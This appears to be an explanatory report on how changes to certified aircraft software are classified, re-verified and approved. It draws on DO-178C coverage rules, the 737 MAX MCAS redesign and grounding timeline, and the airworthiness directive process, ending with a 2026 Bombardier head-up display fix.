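When a manufacturer changes approved software, some of the evidence behind the approval no longer applies. Engineers have to identify that evidence and repeat the reviews, analyses and tests that produced it. How much they must repeat depends mostly on how dangerous a failure would be and how many other parts of the program use the changed part, and much less on how many lines were altered. A fix that takes a programmer a day to write can therefore take months to approve.

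### Minor and major changes

US rules divide design changes into minor and major. Under the eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, a minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major. A manufacturer can get a minor change approved before sending the FAA any data, if it uses a method the agency accepts. For a major change, it must submit the data, show that the change and the areas it affects meet the rules, and certify that it has complied.

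"Appreciable" leaves room for judgment. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2017), an order the agency replaced in 2018, did not let engineers classify a change as major or minor just by counting lines of code. Its examples of possible minor changes included reformatting maintenance information and adjusting a control setting within a range already tested. European guidance is stricter about critical software. Under EASA's *21.A.90A Scope*, a change to code at the two highest software levels is normally major unless it only adjusts a value within a range already verified.

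EASA also treats a change as major by default if a directive makes it mandatory, so a fix can take more work to approve because it is important to safety. The agency can reclassify a simple mandatory fix as minor, since its staff are already involved in the correction.

After the MAX crashes, Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA about any change that would materially alter safety-critical information on an airliner. Such information includes the design and failure modes of any system, such as MCAS, that changes the flight path without a command from the crew. The FAA's draft policy *Classification of Type Design Changes That Would Materially Alter Safety Critical Information* concludes that no such change can be classified as minor.

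### Which rules a changed aircraft must meet

Regulators revise airworthiness rules over the decades that an aircraft type stays in production. A change to the aircraft, and the areas it affects, must generally meet the rules in force when the manufacturer applies for approval of the change. The manufacturer may use earlier rules if the FAA finds that the change is not significant, or that meeting the latest rules would be impractical or add little to safety. Those earlier rules cannot be older than the ones listed in the aircraft's type certificate.

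A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer keeps its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind its certification no longer hold. The FAA also considers earlier design changes, which makes it harder to avoid current rules by splitting a redesign into small steps. Minor changes are automatically not significant, according to the FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016).

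The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000) revised these procedures because manufacturers were designing fewer completely new products and repeatedly changing old ones. A correction to one software function will rarely alter an aircraft's general configuration, so older rules will often still apply. This helps safety fixes, because manufacturers would have another reason to delay repairs if every repair meant bringing the surrounding systems up to current rules.

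The software standard also has several versions, including DO-178B (1992) and DO-178C (2011). The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) lets a company change old software under the version originally used for it, if the company can still use the original plans, processes and development tools. A company that has let them lapse must first update its processes to DO-178C. If the software has caused safety problems in service, the company must also plan how to resolve all the related faults, and must correct any related weakness in its development process before changing the code.

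### What DO-178C requires

DO-178C is not a law, but the FAA accepts it as one way to show that software meets the airworthiness rules. It lists objectives that a developer's evidence must satisfy and leaves the choice of methods largely to the developer. The number of objectives depends on the software's level, which engineers set according to the worst effect a failure could have. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, gives the totals for DO-178B, which uses the same levels:

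| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives in DO-178B |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: the aircraft cannot continue safe flight and landing | 66 |
| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, or a crew too burdened to rely on | 65 |
| C | Major: a smaller but significant loss of safety margin | 57 |
| D | Minor: a slight loss of safety margin or slightly more work for the crew | 28 |
| E | No effect on safety | None |

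Developers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. When engineers change a requirement, they use these links to find the code and tests they need to revisit. For some objectives, someone independent of the development team must check the work, so the programmer who writes a fix cannot complete all the evidence alone.

Tests based on requirements can miss parts of the code. Hayhurst (2001), in a NASA tutorial, gives the example of a requirement to double a number, y. A programmer could write 2 × y, y + y or y ÷ 0.5, and a tester working from the requirement would not know which. The program might also contain code that no requirement calls for. Engineers therefore measure which parts of the code these tests run, a check called structural coverage. If the tests don't run a part, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong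 there.

Under the safety rules, a catastrophic failure should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, but the DO-178 objectives concern whether code is correct, not how often it fails. Rushby suggests that the two are connected because more checking raises the probability that the software contains no dangerous fault at all.

### Five tests instead of sixteen

Level A software must meet a demanding form of structural coverage called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). For every decision in the code, tests must show that each condition can change the decision's result on its own.

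Take the invented airliner whose software reacts dangerously to a false sensor reading. The software pushes the nose down if the angle of attack is high, the flaps are up and the autopilot is off. To fix it, engineers add a fourth condition, that two angle-of-attack sensors agree. Five tests are enough:

| Test | Angle high | Flaps up | Autopilot off | Sensors agree | Pushes nose down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
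| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | **No** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | **No** | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | **No** | Yes | No |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** | No |

Tests 2 to 5 each differ from test 1 in one condition, and each time the result changes. If a programmer forgot the sensor comparison, test 5 would reveal the mistake, because the software would still push the nose down.

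A decision with n independent conditions needs at least n + 1 tests to meet this standard. Testing every combination takes 2^n:

| Conditions | Minimum for MC/DC | Every combination |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 16 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 21 | 1,048,576 |

Researchers are still working on ways to find the smallest set of test cases automatically. *An Efficient Algorithm for Generating Minimal Unique-Cause MC/DC Test cases* (2025) presents a method for decisions in which each condition appears only once.

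Before the fix, the decision had three conditions and needed four tests. The fix adds only one test, but engineers must also rerun the other four because the decision has changed.

Coverage cannot show that a requirement is wrong. The original four tests would all have passed, because nothing required the software to compare two sensors. Rushby attributes most errors in aircraft software to incorrect requirements. MCAS had this kind of flaw, since its code relied on a single sensor, as the design specified.

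### Change impact analysis

Before repeating any tests, engineers carry out a change impact analysis to decide what they need to recheck. The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017), also known as Advisory Circular 00-69, describes the steps, which are recommendations and not binding rules:

1. Identify the released version of the software on which the new version will build.
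2. Summarize the changes and their effects.
3. List the problem reports that the new version will resolve and any functions it will add.
4. Look for changes in eight areas: the software level; the development or test environment; the processes; the tools; the processor and other hardware; the configuration data; the interfaces, inputs and outputs; and the requirements, design and code.
5. For each area that applies, describe the effect and choose the work needed to satisfy DO-178C and keep the system safe.

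In step 4, engineers must check both the code they edited and any other code the edit affects. The sensor fix, for example, resolves one problem report and adds one function, which compares the two sensors. When the sensors disagree, the new code marks the angle reading as invalid, and the software does not push the nose down. The fix leaves the first six areas in step 4 unchanged, so the work comes from the interfaces and from the requirements, design and code.

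Suppose first that the program is well separated, so that only the nose-down function uses the stored angle reading, and it sends its command to only one other component, which moves the stabilizer. Engineers then have one unchanged component to recheck.

Now suppose that the same reading sits in shared memory, where seven more components use it, including the stall warning and the airspeed display. The programmer makes exactly the same edit. These seven components may now receive an invalid reading for the first time, so engineers have eight unchanged components to recheck. If each component has ten tests, the count is:

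| Items to recheck | Well separated | Shared data |
|---|---|---|
| New or changed requirements | 2 | 2 |
| Changed components, including their structural coverage | 1 | 1 |
| Connections: the second sensor's input and each affected component | 2 | 9 |
| Tests of the changed component, including the five above | 12 | 12 |
| Tests of affected components | 10 | 80 |
| Limits on memory, timing, and input and output | 3 | 3 |
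| **Total** | **30** | **107** |

The shared data more than triples the count. The count could rise further if, for example, the stall warning turned out to mishandle an invalid reading, because engineers would then have to change that component too and analyze the effects of that change.

The items also take very different amounts of time. A computer may run dozens of component tests overnight, while a flight test needs an aircraft, a crew and an approved test plan. The FAA's 2017 order listed tests ranging from single-module tests to flight tests and left engineers to choose the ones that suited the change. Under the order, engineers did not necessarily have to measure structural coverage again inside an affected component whose code had not changed, but they did have to check its connections and test the affected functions.

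The same order listed warning signs that a change might reduce safety: less than 5 percent of memory in reserve, less than 10 percent of processing time in reserve, or a need to redo more than half of the coverage analysis for connections between components. A small edit can cross one of these thresholds. If a computer has 20 milliseconds for each cycle of work and uses 17.9, its reserve is 10.5 percent. Adding a sensor comparison that takes 0.2 milliseconds reduces the reserve to 9.5 percent, so engineers would have to examine the timing of the whole program more closely.

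### Evidence on cost and duration

The evidence on what this work costs is thin, and much of it is opinion. In the late 1990s, NASA researchers studied the FAA's software approval process because the industry had complained about cost and delay. Hayhurst, Holloway and Knight report that more than 120 people attended a workshop and recorded over 200 issues. *Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification* (Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues, 1999) reports the survey that followed, which had more than 200 questions and drew 300 responses from software developers, aircraft manufacturers and company engineers who make findings for the FAA.

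Hayhurst and Veerhusen noted in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that many developers in an industry survey thought MC/DC was difficult to achieve and its cost exorbitant. They attributed some of the difficulty to a lack of information about the method. The developers' views show that the requirement was unpopular with people who had to meet it, but not how many hours it took.

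In *Understanding DO-178C Software Certification*, the consultant Hilderman (2014) estimated that DO-178B raised software certification costs by 20 to 40 percent, and that DO-178C could raise them further in some cases. The estimate covers certification in general and does not separate the cost of approving a change to existing software.

For the A350 and 787 defects described earlier, corrected software came between 45 days and almost 13 months after the first order. These periods include finding the cause, designing the fix, waiting for staff and redoing the evidence, and manufacturers may have started before the orders. The dates show that some fixes can get through the process in weeks, but not how much of the longer delays came from certification.

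### Why manufacturers may save up fixes

Some of the work is the same whether a release contains one fix or ten. The company must build the new version, test the whole system, write the summary documents and prepare for inspections. If this takes 1,000 hours and each fix adds another 100, five separate releases would take 5,500 hours, while one release with all five fixes would take 1,500. Airlines also save labor, because they install one update instead of five.

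But combining fixes in one release delays the earlier ones. If a new fix is ready every two months and the manufacturer waits for the fifth, the first is delayed by eight months and the average delay is four months. A large release also makes it harder to trace a new fault to one change, and an airline that has to return to the previous version loses all five fixes.

Authorities accept that approved software can contain known faults. EASA's *AMC 20-189* (2022) gives guidance on managing open problem reports, which record known but unresolved faults, in systems whose failure could have major or worse effects. Manufacturers can therefore leave a tolerable fault for a later release. The arithmetic shows that they have a reason to wait, but not how often they do. A directive with a deadline limits how long they can wait, so the incentive matters most for fixes that no directive requires.

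### The case for repeating the evidence

The best argument for redoing the evidence is that changes introduce faults. Version L104 of the A320's software did so, although Airbus had intended it as an improvement. The checks also have limits, since L104 had been through the approval process before it entered passenger service.

Evidence also has to match the software installed on the aircraft. A test of an earlier version is weak evidence about the new one if engineers have changed an instruction that the test relies on. Even with the same source code, a different compiler setting can produce different machine instructions. Under the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), inspectors check that the software under test came from the company's controlled library and that the correct version is on the aircraft. These checks help prevent a company from testing one version and delivering another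 by mistake.

The industry's safety record is weaker evidence for DO-178 than it may seem. Rushby wrote in 2011 that investigators had not attributed any crash in passenger service to a software error. The MAX crashes came later and resulted largely from what the designers had specified MCAS to do. Rushby also listed other possible reasons for the good record, such as thorough accident investigations, experienced companies and slow changes in aircraft design. Graydon and Holloway concluded in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work. The record is consistent with DO-178 being effective, but it does not show which objectives a manufacturer could safely skip when a fix is urgent.

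### Ways to reduce the work

Reusing evidence is the least controversial approach. If a change neither modifies nor affects a component, engineers can generally keep its existing evidence. Companies can also design components for use in several aircraft, so that they prepare most of the evidence once. The saving depends on the component working under the same conditions. The FAA's 2017 order gave the example of an air data computer from a propeller aircraft that flies below 14,500 feet. A company that moved it to a jet flying at 50,000 feet could not rely on the original approval alone.

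Incremental certification applies the same idea to a computer that runs several programs. An authority accepts the computer and each program separately, and barriers called partitions stop one program from using another's memory or processing time. A company that changes one program can then keep most of the evidence for the others. This is the well-separated case in the example above, and it has the same weakness, because if programs exchange data, a partition will not stop one from sending another a value it cannot handle. Manufacturers must also build in the separation from the start, so it offers little help with an urgent fix to an older program.

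Automated tools can write tests, measure coverage and compare versions. If a tool replaces a check that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies its output, the company must first qualify the tool by showing that it is reliable enough for that use. The same condition would apply to AI tools that draft requirements, code or tests. If a tool generates tests by reading the code, those tests could achieve full coverage and still miss places where the code departs from the requirements. Developers derive tests from the requirements so that the tests can expose these differences.

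A more ambitious proposal is to replace fixed lists of objectives with a safety case, which is a written argument, with evidence for each step, that a particular system is safe. Rushby thinks a safety case could give stronger assurance at lower cost, because engineers could drop work that does not matter for their system and add work that does. After a change, they could also see which steps of the argument the evidence no longer supported. But a safety case draws on less collective experience than a standard does, and a bad one can look convincing. An independent review of the 2006 crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft found that the aircraft's safety case was worthless.

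The FAA, NASA and industry engineers have developed a related approach called the Overarching Properties. A developer would have to show three things, by whatever methods suit the system:

- **Intent:** the specified behavior is what the aircraft actually needs.
- **Correctness:** the software behaves as specified under foreseeable conditions.
- **Innocuity:** anything in the software beyond the specified behavior does no unacceptable harm.

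For MCAS, the important property would have been intent, because a reviewer could have challenged the decision to rely on one sensor even if the code was perfect. However, both this approach and safety cases need reviewers who understand the system well enough to find flaws in an argument. The FAA still lacked that understanding of MCAS in early 2019, and a shorter list of objectives would not have provided it.

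## Why the 737 MAX fix took twenty months

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019 and cleared it to return to service on 18 November 2020, 616 days later. When the grounding began, Boeing's target date for a redesigned MCAS was 30 days away. FAA testing then exposed a dangerous fault that the redesign did not correct, and Boeing did not submit its final design documents until 16 October 2020. Part of the delay came from new safety work and part from repairing earlier mistakes, though for several months the two are hard to separate.

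### The first fix

The redesign kept MCAS but changed how it starts, repeats and stops. The FAA described the main changes in its review of the aircraft:

- **Two sensors.** The software compares the two angle-of-attack sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, it switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight and turns on a warning light.
- **One activation.** MCAS can push the nose down once each time the angle of attack rises too high. Releasing the trim switch no longer resets it. The angle must first fall well below the threshold.
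- **Limited authority.** MCAS stops moving the stabilizer while the pilots can still control the nose with the control column alone.

According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), the left sensor on the Ethiopian flight read 74.5 degrees shortly after takeoff, and the right one read 15.3. The 59.2-degree difference is more than ten times the new threshold, so the redesigned software would have switched MCAS off.

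Boeing could not set the threshold near zero, because two healthy sensors on opposite sides of the fuselage can give slightly different readings. To handle errors below the threshold, the software uses the middle value of the left reading, the right reading and its own previous result. If the left sensor and the previous result are both at 4 degrees while a faulty right sensor swings between 1 and 8, the gap never exceeds the 5.5-degree threshold, so MCAS stays on. The middle value remains 4, so the swings have no effect.

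With only two sensors, the software can detect a disagreement but can't tell which sensor is wrong, so it has to disable MCAS. The FAA compared losing MCAS, which the MAX needs to meet the handling rules, to losing an engine. A twin-engine airliner meets the rules with both engines running, and after one fails it only has to be able to continue and land safely. EASA's own flight tests confirmed that the MAX needs MCAS for full compliance but remains stable and can land safely without it.

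### How the 616 days divide

At first, everyone involved predicted that the fix would take weeks. On 1 April 2019 the FAA expected Boeing's final software package "over the coming weeks," according to the collected statements of the FAA (2021), but said Boeing needed time for more work. It repeated the forecast on 16 April, four days after Boeing's original target date. On 22 May the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, said Boeing still had not submitted its final request to change MCAS.

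The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) gives most of the later dates. The last column of the table is partly a matter of judgment, because Boeing and the regulators often worked at the same time.

| Period | Days | What happened | What mainly took the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March to 26 June 2019 | 105 | Boeing worked on the first fix; the FAA tested it and announced a new risk | Boeing's rework, with FAA review alongside |
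| 26 June to end of November 2019 | 157 | Boeing redesigned the software to use both flight control computers; initial failure tests ended | Boeing's rework and testing |
| End of November 2019 to 15 June 2020 | 198 | Airline crews tested the design in December; the FAA's first listed software audit began in June | Probably documentation and further rework; the pandemic began in this period |
| 15 June to 6 August 2020 | 52 | FAA and Boeing pilots flew the certification tests; the FAA proposed a directive | FAA review |
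| 6 August to 21 September 2020 | 46 | The public commented; the final failure tests and software audit took place | Comment period and FAA review together |
| 21 September to 16 October 2020 | 25 | Regulators finished evaluating pilot training; Boeing completed its final documents | Boeing's documentation |
| 16 October to 18 November 2020 | 33 | The FAA reviewed the documents, approved the design and lifted the grounding | FAA review |

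The FAA had Boeing's complete final documents for only the last 33 days. Its part in the delay was larger than that figure suggests, because its staff had been reviewing drafts and running tests throughout. The FAA counted more than 60,000 hours of its own work, including full-time work by more than 40 people over 22 months. The grounding lasted only 20 months, so some of that work must have been done before it began.

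The 198 days from December 2019 to June 2020 are the hardest to explain. The only dated step in the FAA's timeline between those months is crew testing in the first week of December. Boeing and its supplier rewrote much of the software documentation sometime before the final audits, and this is the most likely explanation for a large part of the gap.

The pandemic appears less in the record than its timing might suggest. EASA reported that the pandemic limited its test pilots' access to Boeing's engineering simulator. For one type of failure, EASA relied partly on other authorities' tests and postponed completing its own. The pandemic may have slowed other work too, but the FAA did not attribute any delay to it in its timeline.

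The legally required comment period probably added little or no delay, because regulators still had other work to finish while it ran. The proposed directive appeared on 6 August 2020 (Federal Register, 2020), and the public had 45 days to respond. The FAA finished its failure tests on 13 August and its last software audit on 14 September. Regulators completed their evaluation of pilot training on 22 September, a day after comments closed.

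### The computer fault

On 26 June 2019 the FAA announced that it had found another potential risk that Boeing would have to correct. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) describes tests that led to a similar finding. Testers in Boeing's engineering simulator imitated two rare hardware failures, one in a flight control computer's processor and one in its memory. The stabilizer pushed the nose down in a way that the FAA's Boeing office considered unacceptable. Boeing later reclassified the failures as catastrophic, the most severe category.

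Comparing the angle-of-attack sensors could not prevent a damaged computer from sending the stabilizer a false command, because both sensors might still give the right reading.

The MAX design also removed a protection that earlier 737s had. On those aircraft, pulling back on the control column interrupts a nose-down command to the stabilizer. MCAS has to work while the pilot is pulling back, so the MAX software disables that interruption while MCAS is active. The FAA pointed to this difference when members of the public asked whether older 737s needed the same correction.

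Each MAX already had two flight control computers, but only one commanded the stabilizer at a time. Boeing's answer was to make them check each other:

1. The standby computer takes in the same data as the computer in command.
2. Each computer calculates what the stabilizer command should be.
3. Each compares its result with the commands that both computers actually send.
4. If a command differs from the calculation for a total of one second, the computer that detected the error takes control and blocks the other one.

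MCAS moves the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, up to 2.5 degrees per activation. A false command would therefore move it about a ninth of that maximum in the second before the monitor responded.

The change also made safety less dependent on quick pilot reactions, which the 2018 directive had still relied on. The FAA now required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabilizer failure not depend on how fast the crew carried out an emergency procedure.

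The monitor created new work. On one of Boeing's test flights, a warning light came on because the two computers were receiving slightly different data. Boeing revised the software so that the light would come on only as intended. To prevent other false alarms, engineers had the standby computer use some of the active computer's commands in its calculation. They then had to add another monitor in case a fault corrupted those commands. Boeing also added a test of the switches that let one computer block the other. The test runs when the system powers up and after every landing.

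### Audits of the software

Earlier checks on the code had not revealed the computer fault. The Technical Advisory Board, a group of outside experts and FAA specialists, examined the software evidence in May 2019. It found no problems in the development process and was highly confident that the software did what its requirements specified. But the board had assumed that those requirements were complete and final, and the simulator tests later showed that they were not.

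After changing the requirements, Boeing also changed how it recorded them. It took charge of the diagrams of how the system should behave, wrote higher-level requirements above them and showed how the two were linked. Collins Aerospace, which supplies the flight control computers, then turned the diagrams into detailed instructions for programmers. The auditors accepted the plans after several revisions.

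Auditors from the FAA, EASA and Transport Canada checked the work in stages. Boeing and Collins had to resolve the findings of each audit before the next could take place, so one weak document could delay every later audit. The FAA's timeline dates the first audit to the week of 15 June 2020 and the final one to 14 September.

The board reported that testing and other verification of the code stayed largely the same. Most of the new work went into the requirements and the documents that connected them to the code. The auditors accepted some known problems in the approved version, which the board agreed posed no safety risk and could wait for later updates.

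### The seven safety issues

The FAA reduced what had to change to seven issues. Boeing's first fix dealt directly with three of them.

| Issue | Correction | When it entered the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1. MCAS relied on one sensor | Compare both sensors | First fix |
| 2. MCAS repeated its commands | Allow one activation per event | First fix |
| 3. Repeated commands could overpower the control column | Limit how far MCAS can move the stabilizer | First fix |
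| 4. Crews could not manage the failure and its many warnings | Revise or add eight crew procedures and train pilots | Computer-based training at first, a simulator session later |
| 5. The alert for disagreeing sensors did not work on every aircraft | Install new display software | Already planned by April 2019 |
| 6. Computer failures could move the stabilizer | Make the two computers check each other | After the simulator tests |
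| 7. A repair shop had miscalibrated a sensor | Add a calibration check after repairs and test the sensors on each aircraft | After the Lion Air investigation |

The list omits a wiring fault that the directive also required airlines to correct. Some wires that powered the stabilizer motor ran too close to the wires that controlled it. A short circuit between them could have moved the stabilizer without a command, and no software change would have removed that risk. The wiring violated a separation rule that the FAA adopted in 2007, so the original certification should have caught the fault. Correcting it involved rerouting wires in 12 areas of the aircraft.

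Pilot training changed along with the software. The original plan was to teach pilots about the new MCAS through a computer course, and the Technical Advisory Board agreed that this was enough. In September 2020, regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union tested the procedures with airline pilots of varied experience. They concluded that MAX pilots needed training in a full flight simulator, and the FAA required it.

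Part of the evidence on how ordinary crews would perform came from a test in December 2019, when four airline crews flew failure scenarios in Boeing's engineering simulator. Three crews came from US airlines and one from Aeromexico. Each faced at least four of seven scenarios, such as a sensor that broke off at takeoff. A test with eight pilots can reveal a confusing procedure, but it is too small to establish whether one crew in 100 would fail. The result matters less than it would have in 2018, because the new design does not rely on a quick response from the crew.

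### What the Technical Advisory Board did

The FAA created the board to challenge the assumptions behind the redesign before the agency approved it. Its members came from the FAA, NASA, the US Air Force and the Volpe Center, a federal transportation research center. None of them had worked on the original certification of the MAX, so the board was independent of the people who had approved MCAS, but not of the FAA.

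It set 11 tasks that Boeing or the FAA had to complete before the aircraft could return. Several concerned gaps in Boeing's safety analysis:

- Boeing had not formally analyzed what would happen if the spoilers, panels on the wings that reduce lift, failed together with the stabilizer controls.
- Its calculations of how failures could combine used inconsistently developed probabilities.
- Neither Boeing nor Collins had explained the cause of two earlier design errors, so similar errors might have remained in the new software.

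Some of this was normal for unfinished work. Boeing had given the FAA a draft of its failure calculations and was still editing it when the board read it. Boeing finished the calculations on 25 August 2020.

The board accepted all 11 tasks as complete and concluded that the redesign was safe and complied with the rules. It also listed eight improvements that could wait. Four were still open when the board finished its work, including a review of which warnings should take priority when several appear at once.

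### The directive and the public's comments

The FAA received about 230 submissions on the proposed directive. Most came from individuals, and others came from airlines, pilots' unions, foreign authorities and victims' families. Many were detailed, and some proposed redesigning the aircraft with smaller engines or longer landing gear.

The final directive differed from the proposal only in minor ways. The FAA simplified and corrected one emergency checklist and fixed a typographical error in another, but did not change the design. It had completed the certification flights five weeks before it published the proposal, so critics could reasonably conclude that it had already made up its mind. But if the FAA had published the proposal earlier, the public would have been commenting on software that was still changing.

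The directive replaced the emergency directive of November 2018. It required the new software, wiring and procedures, and limited which systems could be out of order when a MAX took off. It applied to aircraft that had received their airworthiness certificates before the grounding. Boeing had to make the same changes to the others before delivering them.

### What other authorities wanted

EASA decided early not to simply accept the FAA's findings. It had good reason, because nobody had adequately pointed out MCAS to it as a new or critical function when it first validated the MAX. On 1 April 2019, it told the FAA that it would examine Boeing's corrections and carry out its own wider review of the flight controls, autopilot, displays and warnings.

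That review led to some stricter terms:

- EASA prohibited a type of high-precision approach, because simulator tests did not fully show that the aircraft could fly it safely after a sensor failure.
- It changed the minimum height for using the autopilot. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognize a fault in half a second, and EASA allowed them a full second.
- It let pilots pull a circuit breaker to silence a false stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall.

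The experts disagreed about whether pilots should be allowed to pull the circuit breaker to stop a false stick shaker. EASA allowed it because it found that the false warning added to an already excessive workload, and Transport Canada did the same. The Technical Advisory Board warned that pulling a breaker could have unintended consequences, and recommended it only if tests showed that the noise and shaking interfered with safe flight.

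EASA and Boeing also agreed on improvements to be made after the aircraft returned to service. These included better angle-of-attack data, to be built into later models and retrofitted to existing aircraft, and a study of the warning system within 12 months. EASA classified these as improvements because it did not consider the aircraft unsafe without them.

Canada allowed flights from 20 January 2021, and EASA issued its directive a week later, 70 days after the FAA's decision. China's authority had grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019, two days before the FAA. It accepted the design changes in December 2021, and Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights in January 2023.

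The 616 days include none of these later delays. Foreign authorities may also have lengthened that period, since they took part in the software audits and the training evaluation. But they may have saved time later by doing much of their own review alongside the FAA's.

### What the wait cost

Once the MAX stopped flying, further delay no longer exposed passengers to the original MCAS, and the main harm from waiting was financial.

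In its financial results of 29 January 2020, Boeing estimated that the grounding would cost it about $18.6 billion. This included $8.3 billion in compensation to customers, $6.3 billion in higher production costs and about $4 billion to halt and restart production. Over the 616 days of the grounding, the total comes to about $30 million a day. The estimate excludes losses that airlines and suppliers bore themselves, and Boeing made it when it still expected the MAX to return in mid-2020.

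Most of the cost of the grounding fell on Boeing, which could do the most to shorten it by submitting complete evidence. The grounding also gave the FAA time to look for faults beyond MCAS. If the fleet had still been flying with the original software, a long search for rare failures would have left passengers exposed to a much more likely one.

### Whether the review took too long

The computer fault is the best evidence that the extra time was worthwhile. If the FAA had approved the first fix in spring 2019, airlines would have resumed flights with the faulty wiring and a computer that could push the nose down after a single hardware failure. These dangers were much less likely than the sensor failures behind the crashes, since the FAA described the computer fault as extremely remote. Correcting them made the aircraft safer, but probably by much less than the first fix did.

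The FAA might have approved the first fix and ordered the rest later, with a deadline based on risk, as it does for defects discovered in service. But before it approves a changed design, it must find that no single failure, however rare, can prevent a safe flight and landing. A fault that airlines would have months to address if it were discovered in service can therefore block a fix that would make the aircraft safer. The delay did not endanger passengers while the MAX was grounded, but a similar delay could if the fleet were still flying.

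There is also good evidence that Boeing caused much of the delay. It delivered the final documents 18 months after its original target date for the redesign. Besides the gaps the Technical Advisory Board found, EASA's pilots got simulator results that differed from those in Boeing's documents. EASA also found weaknesses in the safety analyses of other systems and concluded that the problems behind MCAS "were not an isolated case."

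These two explanations overlap. The tests of June 2019 revealed a real danger, and Boeing needed months to remove it. But the original safety analysis should have identified both this danger and the wiring problem before the MAX entered service. The FAA shares responsibility for both failures because it certified the aircraft. Much of the grounding is therefore better understood as a late certification of the MAX's flight controls than as the time needed to approve a software change.

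### Whether the review was too lenient

Some critics thought the 20-month review left too much unchanged. The Families of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 told the FAA that MCAS should be removed from the aircraft. The group and the British Airline Pilots Association also wanted a third source of angle-of-attack data, so that the software could identify a faulty sensor and keep working. The FAA replied that a third source was unnecessary because the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS.

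The pilots' association and Turkey's aviation authority raised a narrower objection. If the computers detect an electrical failure in one sensor's circuit, MCAS keeps operating on the other sensor alone, much as in the original design. The FAA answered that a second, undetected failure on the same flight would be extremely improbable, and that if one occurred, MCAS would activate only once, which pilots could control.

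The FAA found the dispute over cockpit warnings harder to settle. When it first certified the MAX, it granted Boeing an exception from parts of the current rule on crew alerts because the aircraft was a derivative of an older one. The pilots in both crashes faced several warnings at once. The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, a union that also represents FAA engineers, asked the agency not to extend the exception to the cockpit changes in the fix. The FAA declined, saying that the similar system on the previous 737 had proved safe in service and that the agency had no factual basis for requiring more.

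The Senate Commerce Committee's *Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25*, an unsigned critique on a US Senate website, argues that the FAA accepted new procedures and training in place of a warning system that met the latest rule. It also lists several rules the original MAX appears to have broken, including the requirement that an aircraft stay controllable after a single failure.

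The previous 737's safety record is relevant, but it does not fully answer the critics, because that aircraft did not have MCAS. EASA also found that each generation of the 737 depended more heavily on angle-of-attack data than the last. One bad sensor could therefore cause more confusion in a MAX than in an early 737. EASA's simulator sessions and other evaluations also revealed several weaknesses in the warning system.

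EASA nevertheless judged that revised procedures and training were enough for the MAX to return to service, and left the better sensor data and the study of the warnings for later. This supports the critics' view that the 2020 design could be safer, but not their view that it was too dangerous to approve.

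## Ordering a fix onto every aircraft

Airlines had a strong financial reason to install the 737 MAX's new software quickly, because they could not earn revenue from the aircraft while regulators kept it grounded. Most aircraft with a known defect keep flying, however, and some owners will not pay for a correction until an airworthiness directive legally requires it. If the FAA does not consider the defect urgent, the last aircraft may get the fix years after the manufacturer has it ready.

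### From finding to final rule

An ordinary directive begins when the FAA finds an unsafe condition. FAA staff may ask the manufacturer and operators for technical facts at this stage, but may not show them a draft of the directive. The agency then publishes its proposal in the Federal Register, and Department of Transportation policy normally gives the public at least 30 days to comment. A draft of the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives Manual*, meant to replace the 2010 edition, explains the procedure and its legal basis.

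Much of the paperwork exists because a directive is a federal regulation, which anyone it harms can challenge in court. Judges review whether the record supports the FAA's facts, whether its conclusions are reasonable and how well it explained them. If the FAA fails this review, the court can overturn the directive or make the agency repeat the whole process. The FAA therefore has to put a record of any substantive private conversation about the rule in the public file. If the agency wants to rely on information it learns after comments close, it should reopen the comment period.

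Comments can change the final rule only within limits. The FAA may add a requirement that follows logically from the proposal, such as an inspection to confirm that a modification worked. It needs further rulemaking to add a modification to a different part of the aircraft or to shorten the compliance period (the time owners have to do the work). Suppose the FAA proposes 60 months and a pilots' union persuades it that 48 would be safer. If a second proposal takes six months, the deadline will be six months earlier instead of twelve.

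Once the rule is final, an owner can still ask the FAA to approve an alternative method of compliance. Owners particularly need this option for software, because if a directive names a single version, anyone who installs a newer and better one is in violation until the FAA agrees to it. Authorities can avoid this problem by writing the directive to accept later approved versions.

### Head-up displays in 734 business jets

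In a typical example, the FAA published a proposal on 27 November 2026 covering Bombardier's Global 5000, 5500, 6000 and 6500 business jets. Pilots of these jets can read speed, altitude and guidance from a head-up display, a transparent screen in their line of sight. When the power comes on, software should check the display's graphics chip for memory errors and blank the screen if it finds a fault.

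According to Transport Canada's *Airworthiness Directive CF-2026-15* (2026), the display program in version 5.8 of the avionics software can fail to read those errors. The screen could then show a false airspeed during takeoff, or a false altitude or flight path on approach. Ryan reports in *FAA Targets Head-Up Display Flaw in Bombardier Jets* (2026) that the FAA warned of disorientation, loss of control and flight into terrain.

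A pilot would see false data only if the memory failed and the software didn't detect the failure. Even then, the main displays on the instrument panel would still be right. This is probably why Transport Canada gave owners 60 months to install the corrected version, 5.9, and why the FAA proposes to do the same.

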